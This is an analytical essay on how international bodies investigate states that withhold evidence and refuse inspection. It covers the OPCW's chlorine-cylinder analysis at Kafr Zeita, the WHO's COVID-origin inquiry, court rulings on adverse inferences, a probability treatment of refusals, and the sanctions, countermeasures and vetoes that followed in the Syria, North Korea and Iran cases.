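People who escape a country are not a random sample of its population. Most who leave North Korea come from provinces near the Chinese border, and some witnesses had been away for years. In January 2015 Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known camp survivor and one of the public witnesses, admitted that parts of his story were wrong, including which camp some events had happened in. North Korea said this discredited the whole report, which was a weak argument because the commission had hundreds of other witnesses. Still, the episode is a good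 reason not to let any finding depend on one person.

The ILO's second commission on Myanmar also could not visit the country, but it drew on testimony from 107 witnesses, according to the ILO's *Towards Freedom and Dignity in Myanmar* (2023).

### The chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita

A chemical attack leaves physical evidence, and people can carry some of it across a border. The OPCW split its investigation of chemical attacks in Syria between two teams. A fact-finding mission determined whether someone had used a chemical weapon, and from 2019 an identification team tried to establish who. OPCW members created the identification team after a Russian veto ended an earlier joint body with the UN. President Assad's government never let it into Syria.

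OPCW (2026) describes in unusual detail the team's investigation of an attack on 1 October 2016 at Kafr Zeita, an opposition-held town north of the city of Hama. A yellow industrial gas cylinder struck the top of a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital and released chlorine, which injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more. The fact-finding mission had already found reasonable grounds to believe that the cylinder was used as a weapon (OPCW, 2022). The identification team had to work out who had delivered it, and whether Assad's opponents had staged the attack to blame him.

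The OPCW received the cylinder on 12 April 2017, more than six months after the attack. It could document who handled the cylinder from then on (the chain of custody), but other people had held it before, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether they had altered it or brought it from somewhere else. The team tried to answer this with chemistry and physics.

It took 12 samples from the cylinder. If liquefied chlorine had poured out of a broken valve and down the side, it should have left stronger traces at the neck than on the body. The rust on the neck contained seven times as much chloride as the rust on the body. Chlorine also reacts with the type of paint on the cylinder to form a particular fatty acid, and the paint on the neck had 21 times as much of it.

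The brass valve helped to date the release. Chlorine gas strips the zinc out of brass and leaves a red-brown layer of copper, which corrosion later covers. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show the red-brown layer, and photographs taken several months later show the corrosion. The cylinder had therefore released its chlorine shortly before the first photographs, so it could not have been an old one from an earlier attack. This is perhaps the best evidence in the case, because it depends on photographs the team could authenticate, not on the honesty of whoever kept the cylinder afterwards.

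An expert on impacts then compared the dents with computer simulations and concluded that the cylinder had hit the ground at 120 metres a second, within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the slope. The sides of the valley were only 20 to 30 metres high. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls from a height *h* lands at a speed of

√(2 × 9.8 × *h*)

so a fall of 30 metres gives about 24 metres a second, and a speed of 120 requires a fall of more than 700 metres. Nobody could have produced the damage by pushing the cylinder off a ridge.

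A second expert simulated more than 40,000 drops from aircraft at different heights and speeds. The damage matched a drop from a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast helicopter above 550 metres, or a plane below 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and a plane would have needed a flight path that did not fit their accounts.

The armed opposition had no crewed aircraft in 2016. The team examined 13 airbases within range of an Mi-8/17, the type of helicopter it had identified. Opposition forces held six of them, and the team excluded others using satellite images, military analysis and witness statements. At least five spotters who watched for aircraft around Hama pointed to Hama Airbase. The team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter from that base, under the control of a government unit called the Tiger Forces,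 had dropped the cylinder.

The evidence is weaker towards the end of this chain. Russia also flew Mi-8/17 helicopters in Syria, and the team excluded a Russian one mainly because it had no information that one was involved. It also relied on other attacks in which it or earlier investigators had attributed similar cylinders to Syrian forces. The team received recordings supposedly of the pilot talking to the airbase but could not authenticate them, and it could not establish who had given the order.

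### The argument about staging

Assad's government and Russia had long claimed that armed groups staged chemical attacks. The OPCW's own staff had also disagreed about an attack at Douma in April 2018. In a leaked engineering assessment, one inspector judged it more likely that the cylinders had been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft, but the identification team later concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped them.

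At Kafr Zeita the team tested whether the evidence had been staged. Someone faking it would have needed several chemicals to reproduce the traces, in the right proportions from top to bottom, and a way to dent the cylinder as a long fall would. The team also considered the munition's design, a cylinder in a metal cradle with three fins, which investigators had not recorded before but Syrian forces used repeatedly afterwards. A faker would probably have copied a weapon the government was already known for. This is a decent argument, though it depends on how complete the record of earlier attacks is.

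In March 2026 Russia's representative told the Security Council that the team's report was "reminiscent of a B-grade action movie" and that neither testimony nor evidence supported its conclusions, according to the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria's Chemical-Weapons Programme*. That description of the report is plainly wrong, since the team assessed 53 witness statements and the results from 13 samples. China's representative said the team had been "highly controversial" since its inception.

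A better objection is that an investigation from outside depends on people who had reason to want Assad blamed, such as residents of opposition-held towns and governments that opposed him. The team could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by choosing tests whose results those people could not easily have arranged. The team also asked Assad's government for its evidence and received nothing concrete.

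### What inspectors found after Assad fell

The fall of Assad's government in December 2024 gave the OPCW a rare chance to check its conclusions. For eleven years it had tried to verify the list of chemical weapons that Syria declared on joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW (2024) reported in the month the government fell that 19 questions were still open and that significant amounts of chemical weapons might be undeclared.

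That assessment was right. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations, and more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations. Laboratories identified two chemical warfare agents in samples from buried barrels. In May inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents.

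*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the August 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, which killed an estimated 1,400 people. Assad's government had blamed rebels for that attack. The find shows that the government had rockets of this type, which makes its claim harder to believe, though it does not show who fired the ones used in 2013.

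In June the new government corrected the declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions (Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). Two months later the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 chemical bombs, the first destroyed with the new government's cooperation (Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*). In November Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that inspectors had found what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

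The new government is not neutral, since its leaders fought Assad and benefit from exposing him. But OPCW inspectors examined the bombs and took the samples themselves, so the main result does not depend on the government's word.

Access came too late for some of the evidence. In January 2026 inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to see 75 undeclared cylinders that Syria had reported, but the cylinders were gone. The inspectors later saw pieces in a scrapyard that might have come from them. The identification team never reached Kafr Zeita, at first because Assad's government kept it out and then because of security and practical problems. Its experts thought a visit would add little after so many years. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe the country could ever produce a completely accurate declaration.

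### The missing records from Wuhan

Of these cases, the inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 most resembles an investigation of an AI laboratory. If the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the best evidence would be in notebooks, freezers and computers, where satellites cannot detect it. The World Health Organization (WHO) has no right to demand that evidence. Its members must share public-health information about a dangerous outbreak, but they have not agreed to let inspectors search their laboratories.

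In January and February 2021 a first team of international scientists spent four weeks in Wuhan, half of it in quarantine, and visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology for a few hours. Their joint report with Chinese scientists called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". But some members said China had refused them the raw data on early patients, and WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis thoroughly enough. Being allowed in was of very little use without access to records. That July China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which would have included audits of laboratories.

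WHO then turned to an advisory group of 27 experts, which published *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) after more than three years of work. The group considered an animal origin the "best supported hypothesis", according to The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (2025), and found no scientific evidence that the virus was deliberately manipulated in a laboratory and then escaped.

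However, an accident would not have required manipulation, since a laboratory can also leak a natural virus it has collected. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports that the group could not rule out an accident. WHO (2025) repeated the group's explanation that it had not received much of the information needed to fully evaluate every hypothesis.

MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025) lists what WHO wanted from China: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and biosafety conditions at the city's laboratories. The sequences could help show how early infections were related. Records of the animals could lead to the farms that supplied them. Laboratory records could show whether anyone in Wuhan had been working with a close relative of the virus.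 Complete records that showed no such work would considerably weaken the case for a leak.

The available evidence is also uneven. In early 2023 foreign scientists found and downloaded genetic data from swabs taken at a Wuhan market, which Chinese researchers had uploaded, before it disappeared from the database. The data showed that raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, had been at stalls where swabs tested positive. This supported an animal origin but did not prove that any of the animals was infected. Nobody outside China has obtained comparable records from the laboratories, so the balance of published evidence partly reflects what investigators could examine.

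In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's original members defended its conclusions, writing that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. Of the other four, one had resigned shortly before the group's report was published, and three had asked WHO to leave their names off it.

China denies that a laboratory leak happened and has suggested extending the search to other countries, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *WHO experts issue final report on COVID-19's origin*. Other governments have also withheld evidence. WHO asked to see their intelligence reports on the virus's origin, but these remain largely secret. The CIA said in January 2025 that it favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence, but outsiders cannot check its reasons.

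### How sure an investigating body must be

The North Korea commission and the OPCW's identification team both used "reasonable grounds" to believe as their standard of proof. For the commission, this meant a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would lead a reasonable and careful person to believe that an event had happened. The OPCW's team describes it as the standard that international fact-finding bodies consistently use.

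This standard is well below what a criminal court needs to convict. At the International Criminal Court, judges can issue an arrest warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime. They need substantial grounds to send the case to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. None of these standards has an official percentage, but the first clearly leaves room for the suspect to be innocent.

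A lower standard makes sense for a body that cannot search buildings or compel witnesses. The OPCW's team also says that it does not assign criminal guilt or make the final finding that a state has broken the Convention. But governments can treat its findings almost as a verdict. In 2021, after the team's first report had attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force, OPCW members suspended several of Syria's rights, including its right to vote. The finds of 2026 support that decision, but the members made it on evidence that a criminal court might have considered insufficient.

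WHO's advisory group compared the explanations and named the one with the most support, rather than applying a legal standard. This avoids choosing a threshold, but the "best supported" hypothesis might be only moderately likely.

### When one state controls the evidence

International courts have had to decide how much they can infer when the accused government holds most of the evidence. The leading case began on 22 October 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines.

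In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control over its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines that had struck British ships there, and did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because such control can keep the other state from getting direct proof, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the strait closely, and experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. Although the Court never determined who had laid them, it held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known of the danger and had not warned the ships.

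Britain withheld evidence in this case too, refusing to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy. The Court declined to draw any conclusion against it from the refusal. Britain had also swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, although it relied on what the sweep had found. So a state may not enter another's territory just because it expects to find proof there.

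The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in *Velásquez Rodríguez* (1988), a case about a student who disappeared in Honduras in 1981. The Court reasoned that forced disappearances are meant to leave no evidence, and that the state controls the means of finding out what happened. It therefore accepted a two-step proof. Testimony and other evidence established that the authorities had carried out or tolerated 100 to 150 disappearances between 1981 and 1984, and circumstantial evidence then connected the student's case to that practice.

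The Court also held that it could treat a government's silence or evasive answers as an admission, unless something else in the record contradicted the allegation. It did not rely on silence alone, though. It also knew that giving evidence could be dangerous. In January 1988 gunmen killed one man who had testified and another whom the Court had summoned.

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court or investigator draws against a party because it withheld evidence it controlled. The World Trade Organization's *Canada–Aircraft* case (1999) is a useful example because the secret was ordinary business information. Brazil claimed that Canada was unlawfully subsidizing exports of regional jets. The panel hearing the case asked Canada for details of its financing for one sale, and Canada refused, arguing that the panel's procedures would not adequately protect the information.

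The panel did not find against Canada on that sale. On appeal, the Appellate Body held that Canada had a duty to provide the information and that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal. It said it might well have drawn one itself, but that the panel had not made a legal error by declining to. It also said that such an inference must follow reasonably from all the facts, including the refusal, and is not a punishment for withholding evidence.

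The International Court of Justice was more reserved in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s and asked the Court to demand the full minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, parts of which Serbia had blacked out. The Court declined, noting that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It also required "fully conclusive" proof of such a grave charge. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995 and that Serbia had failed to prevent it, but it did not find Serbia itself responsible for committing it.

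The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He argued that the blacked-out passages could have helped answer the central questions, and that the Court should have asked for them. He had a good point, because if a court requires more proof for a graver charge but does little about missing documents, the governments that have acted worst gain the most from hiding them. But a finding of genocide has such serious consequences that judges have good reason not to base it on what a document might contain. The Court could have reduced the problem by asking for the documents first and deciding afterwards what a refusal meant.

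### How much a refusal should count

How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent states would also refuse. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

Imagine 1,000 states, each under a similar accusation, and suppose that 100 of them are violating an agreement. Before an inspectorate asks for entry, the chance that any one of them is a violator is 10 percent. Suppose also that 90 percent of violators refuse entry. The result then depends on the other 900 states:

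| How often compliant states refuse | Violators that refuse | Compliant states that refuse | Chance that a refusing state is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 90 ÷ 360 = 25% |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 90 ÷ 135 = about 67% |

In the first row, a refusal raises the probability that the state is guilty from 10 to 25 percent, so it is still probably innocent. In the second row, a refusal means the state is probably guilty. Violators behave the same way in both rows, so the difference comes only from how innocent states behave.

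More generally, if *p* is the earlier suspicion, *v* the share of violators that refuse and *c* the share of compliant states that refuse, the new suspicion is

*pv* ÷ (*pv* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

The ratio of *v* to *c* measures how strong a refusal is as evidence. It is 3 in the first row and 18 in the second. If violators and innocent states refuse equally often, the ratio is 1 and a refusal provides no evidence either way.

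The earlier suspicion also matters. If *p* is 50 percent instead of 10, even the weaker refusal raises it to 75 percent. When North Korea refused the special inspection in 1993, the agency already had samples that contradicted the country's declaration, so the refusal added to a strong suspicion. A refusal in response to a vague accusation should count for much less.

An inspectorate can make a refusal more informative by giving innocent states fewer reasons to refuse. The managed access rules for chemical inspections serve this purpose. A government that rejects a narrow request that protects its secrets well looks more suspicious than one that rejects a demand to see everything. But as *Canada–Aircraft* showed, a government may sincerely doubt that the protection will work.

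Violators can adapt too. If everyone treats a refusal as near proof of guilt, some violators will admit the inspectors and rely on hiding the evidence. Suppose that only half of the violators refuse, while 5 percent of compliant states still do. The chance that a refusing state is a violator falls from 67 to about 53 percent, and the other 50 of the 100 violators are among the states that cooperated. An inspectorate should therefore not treat cooperation as proof of innocence.

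Counting each new refusal as fresh evidence would also be a mistake. Two refusals that each have a ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 9 only if they are independent. A government that keeps inspectors out of one military base to protect its secrets will probably keep them out of the next one for the same reason, so the tenth refusal may add almost nothing to the first.

China's refusal to cooperate with the COVID-19 inquiry is weak evidence for a laboratory leak over a market origin. China withheld information about the animals in Wuhan's markets as well as about the city's laboratories. Proof that the pandemic began with either the wildlife trade or a laboratory accident would have embarrassed the government, so it had a reason to withhold everything. The refusal is better evidence that China did not want outsiders to settle the question.

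Even a strong inference from a refusal extends only to what the missing evidence could have shown. If a government refuses to open a building, it may be reasonable to conclude that it is hiding something there, but this could be an unrelated weapon, a corrupt contract or an embarrassing failure. Saddam Hussein, for example, was partly hiding the fact that he no longer had his weapons.

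## What other states can do once a violation is found

When an investigating body reports a violation, other governments decide how to respond. Their options range from publishing the finding to going to war. A government can take some of the milder steps by itself, but sanctions that bind every UN member require a Security Council decision, which any permanent member can veto.

### Publicity and lost voting rights

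Unlike the reports of ILO commissions, the IAEA's reports on individual countries are normally confidential unless its Board releases them, although journalists often obtain them. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in June 2025, it also decided to publish its resolution (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025) and the reports behind it. Publication alone seldom changes a government's behaviour. It mostly helps by giving other governments, companies and courts information they can act on.

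A treaty organization can also suspend some of a member's rights. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's full membership can do this if a state has not corrected a violation by the Executive Council's deadline. Members first used this power on 21 April 2021, against Syria, after the identification team's first report. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that Syria lost its rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the organization.

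OPCW member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021). The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it got 85 percent. Russia opposed it but had no veto. A UN official told the Security Council that the suspension would last until the OPCW's Director-General reported that Syria had taken all the required steps.

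DW called the suspension "largely symbolic", which seems fair, because President Assad's government still did not correct its declaration or admit the identification team. The OPCW had few stronger measures of its own. According to Syria Direct, the OPCW cannot expel a member, though it can recommend collective measures to other states and take grave cases to the UN. The ban on expulsion is sensible, because a state outside the organization could argue that it no longer had to declare its weapons or admit inspectors.

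### Trade and financial pressure

A government can also reduce its trade, aid or diplomatic contact with a violator. If it has no legal obligation to provide these, it needs no special legal justification or approval from any organization. Lawyers call this unfriendly but lawful conduct retorsion. One example is the European Union's withdrawal of trade preferences it had voluntarily granted to Belarus.

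The United States can do more than most governments because so many banks need access to its financial system. In September 2026 it targeted two companies and three people it accused of using digital currencies to help Iran evade sanctions, according to the Associated Press article *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). A foreign bank may stop dealing with such a company even if the bank's own government does not object.

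Most other governments need to coordinate, because if one country stops buying a violator's gas, another may buy it at a discount. An organization's recommendation, such as an Article 33 resolution at the ILO, gives governments a common date and reason to act, but they can ignore the recommendation.

### Countermeasures

Sometimes a government wants to withhold something it does owe the violator, such as landing rights under an air transport agreement. Withholding it would normally be a violation in itself, but is allowed under conditions set out in Articles 49 to 54 of the articles on state responsibility, written by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as statements of customary law.

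Under these articles, a state injured by another state's wrongful act may take countermeasures, which means temporarily not performing an obligation it owes to that state. It must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The purpose must be to make the other state stop the violation and repair the harm, not to punish it. The injured state should choose a measure it can reverse, and must end it once the other state complies. Countermeasures may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the protection of diplomats.

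Countermeasures must be proportionate. Article 51 of the UN's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires them to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the violation was and which rights it affected.

A 1978 dispute between the United States and France shows how a state can respond when another breaks an agreement. Pan Am wanted to move its Paris-bound passengers to a smaller plane in London, and France refused to allow it. The United States then ordered a halt to certain Air France flights to Los Angeles, but the two governments agreed to arbitration before the order took effect. The tribunal held that France had broken their air transport agreement and that the American response was lawful. The French refusal and the American order concerned the same agreement and had roughly similar effects, which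 made it easier to show that the response was proportionate.

When Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia responded in 1992 by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken its treaty with Czechoslovakia, but that taking so much of a shared river was a disproportionate response.

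A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If the other state turns out not to have broken any obligation, the state that retaliated has itself acted wrongfully, even if it acted in good faith. An independent finding does not bind a later court, but it is quite valuable to a government considering countermeasures because it makes this mistake less likely.

It is less clear who may act when many states have joined a treaty and a violation harms none of them in particular. For example, a government that mistreats its own workers does not obviously injure the other parties to a labor treaty. The Commission described countermeasures by uninjured states as a controversial and "embryonic" practice, and Article 54 leaves open whether they are allowed. States have a stronger basis for acting under arms control treaties. Under Article 42, a violation can injure every party if it radically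 changes the position of all of them. The Commission's standard example is a disarmament treaty, because each party gives up its weapons on the understanding that the others will too.

### Sanctions and force

Governments must apply Security Council sanctions imposed under Article 41 of the UN Charter, even if they would rather keep trading with the target. In 2006 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities, and when Iran did not, the Council adopted a series of sanctions resolutions, with Russia and China voting in favor. The Council could act, as it had against Iraq in the 1990s, because no permanent member was determined to protect the target.

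A finding that a state has broken an inspection agreement does not in itself give other states the right to use force against it. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states unless the Security Council authorizes it under Article 42 or a state is defending itself against an armed attack under Article 51. Many governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might arise in a few years.

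### How a veto can end an investigation

Besides vetoing sanctions, a permanent member can protect itself or a partner by vetoing the renewal of the body that collects the evidence. This is easiest when its mandate expires every year, because a veto then closes the body without a vote to abolish it.

Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint OPCW-UN investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The Council, including Russia, had created the investigation unanimously in August 2015. The investigators attributed some attacks to Syrian government forces and others to the Islamic State group. On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. Two days later, they reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed two more attempts at renewal in November, and the mandate expired.

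Russia's complaint that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun was accurate and reasonable, but it was a better reason to ask for a visit than to end the whole investigation.

In June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify who had used chemical weapons, and it then set up a team to do so. Russia argued that only the Security Council had this power. By blocking the first investigation, Russia had helped move the work to the OPCW, where Russia had less control because no state has a veto. This made the new team's mandate more secure than the old one's, and the team's findings led to the suspension of Syria's voting rights.

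For 14 years, a panel monitored UN sanctions on North Korea and reported on violations. Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, and China abstained. Russia was by then getting weapons from North Korea for its war in Ukraine, so it had an obvious interest in ending the reports. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel's replacement is weaker.

Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. The team can publish material that Russia would have tried to keep out of a UN report. But the old UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts and had the authority to ask any government for information. The new team includes only governments opposed to North Korea, so other states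 will find its conclusions easier to dismiss.

### The finding against Iran and the attack that followed

Iran's recent history includes most of these consequences. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, when the Board passed a later resolution on the same subject.)

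The finding was mostly about old activities. Inspectors had detected man-made uranium particles at sites Iran had not declared. The agency concluded that three of these sites had been part of a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from it at an undeclared site, Turquzabad, until 2018. Iran had cleaned up sites and not given a credible explanation for the particles. The agency did not know whether the missing nuclear material still existed.

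The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The Board postponed its report to the Security Council and expressed support for the ongoing talks between Iran and the United States.

Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant, as UN Geneva (2025) reported. The plant was at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The visit did not take place because Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attack, and the war lasted 12 days.

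Israel argued it had to act before Iran could build a nuclear weapon, and the United States said it was defending Israel. The Arms Control Association calls the attacks illegal. The Security Council had not authorized them, and the Board's finding did little to support the claim of self-defence, since it described unexplained material from a past programme rather than an imminent attack.

### The uranium that inspectors can no longer find

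Before the war, inspectors knew where Iran's declared uranium was. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent uranium-235, a short technical step from the roughly 90 percent normally used in weapons. Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* notes that this was enough for about ten bombs by an IAEA yardstick, if Iran enriched it further. The yardstick is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for one bomb:

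440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. By November 2025, inspectors had visited some of the 13 undamaged nuclear facilities but none of the seven damaged in the attacks. The agency should have been checking Iran's highly enriched uranium every month, but it had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where material is, which inspectors build from visits, seals and cameras. Inspectors can't restore this record just by going back, because they would also have to work out what happened while they were away.

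The agency turned to commercial satellite images. In February 2026 these showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, and the agency could not tell what Iran was doing at its enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow.

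That month Iran told the agency that the attacks and the threat of more had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable." The claim of impracticability is reasonable for a collapsed building that may contain unexploded bombs, but it does not explain why Iran could not report what it knew about its own uranium.

Iran would also struggle to justify its refusal as a countermeasure against Israel and the United States. A countermeasure excuses a state only for violating obligations it owes to the state that acted wrongfully first, and Iran owes its safeguards obligations to the agency.

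A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities. Afterwards, inspectors got into only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power plant, which they visited in September.

### Snapback

The UN sanctions on Iran returned between the two wars through a procedure called snapback. It comes from Resolution 2231 of 2015, in which the Security Council endorsed Iran's nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted wider monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions.

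Western governments worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could therefore notify the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions came back automatically.

This reversed the effect of the veto. Russia could veto new sanctions, but to stop these it needed the Council to pass a resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto. The embargo on Iraq had worked in a similar way. A veto always preserves the outcome that follows when the Council makes no decision, so the drafters' choice of that outcome matters a great deal.

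France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in late August 2025. They pointed out that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits and restricted inspections since 2019. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The UN records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin.

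According to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September 2025. Daily Excelsior's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran ‘snapback’ sanctions ahead of deadline* lists them as an arms embargo, restrictions on ballistic missiles, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on producing nuclear-related technology.

Russia, China and Iran say that none of this was valid. Russia argues that the three European states had violated the deal themselves and had no right to trigger the procedure. China blames the United States, which left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while Iran was still complying. Both countries say the UN sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025.

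China's account of how the deal broke down is largely right, but it is weaker as an argument that the procedure was invalid. The British representative noted that a participant needed only to notify the Council of what it *believed* was significant non-performance, and the three European states had never left the deal. The expiry date doesn't help Russia and China much either, because the sanctions returned three weeks before it. The date matters only if the procedure was invalid for some other reason. Still, no court has ruled on the question, and Russian ports and Chinese banks will follow their own governments.

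The drafters had protected the sanctions on Iran from a veto, but not the appointment of the people who would monitor them. The Council's sanctions committee on Iran needs a chair, and Council members must accept the candidates for its panel of experts. In April 2026 China and Russia rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The committee still had no chair in September. On 17 September, 11 Council members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, so the panel ended without ever having had any members.

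In June, Liberia suggested that UN staff report on the sanctions for the time being. The United States now wants a panel outside the UN, like the one it and its allies set up for North Korea. It announced the plan on 1 October but did not explain how the panel would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

### The referral of September 2026

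The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Support had grown a little since the finding in June 2025, but the report came fifteen months after that finding and almost a year after the sanctions had returned. By then the Council had little left to add, even without the threat of a veto.

The Council met in late October. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran to admit inspectors without further delay, and Iran's ambassador complained that the Council had been silent about the attacks on his country. According to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*, President Trump was threatening to renew the strikes.

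In mid-November the agency reported that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. It also didn't know exactly where at Isfahan the new enrichment plant was. Nobody outside Iran had verified its most sensitive uranium for 17 months, though this does not mean that Iran has diverted any material. Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran had not accepted a timetable, and says it will allow verification only as part of a wider agreement with the United States.

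### Whether consequences bring inspectors back

Sanctions probably helped to bring about the 2015 deal. Iran's economy had suffered, the deal lifted the sanctions, and Iran accepted more inspection than it had before. According to the UN's record, France told the Council in 2015 that the result vindicated its policy of combining sanctions with dialogue. But sanctions alone were not enough. Iran added thousands of centrifuges while they were in force, and the talks became serious only when the United States signalled that it might accept some enrichment.

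The threat of snapback had a similar effect for a few weeks. The European governments offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious talks. In September 2025, before the 30 days ended, Iran and the agency announced an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The Europeans did not think this was enough and let the sanctions return. The agreement achieved little after that, and Iran formally cancelled it when the Board passed another critical resolution in November, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

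This suggests that threatening a penalty helps inspectors more than imposing it, at least when the target sees no realistic way to get the penalty lifted. The United States had restored sanctions in 2018 while Iran was keeping its side of the nuclear deal, so Iran had less reason to believe that concessions would bring lasting relief.

In June 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, reminded other governments that Israel had attacked less than 24 hours after the IAEA Board's finding, and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover for an attack (Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*). The finding almost certainly did not cause the war, since Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. But a government deciding whether to let inspectors in will notice that Iran's declared sites, which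 inspectors had visited for years, were among the first targets.

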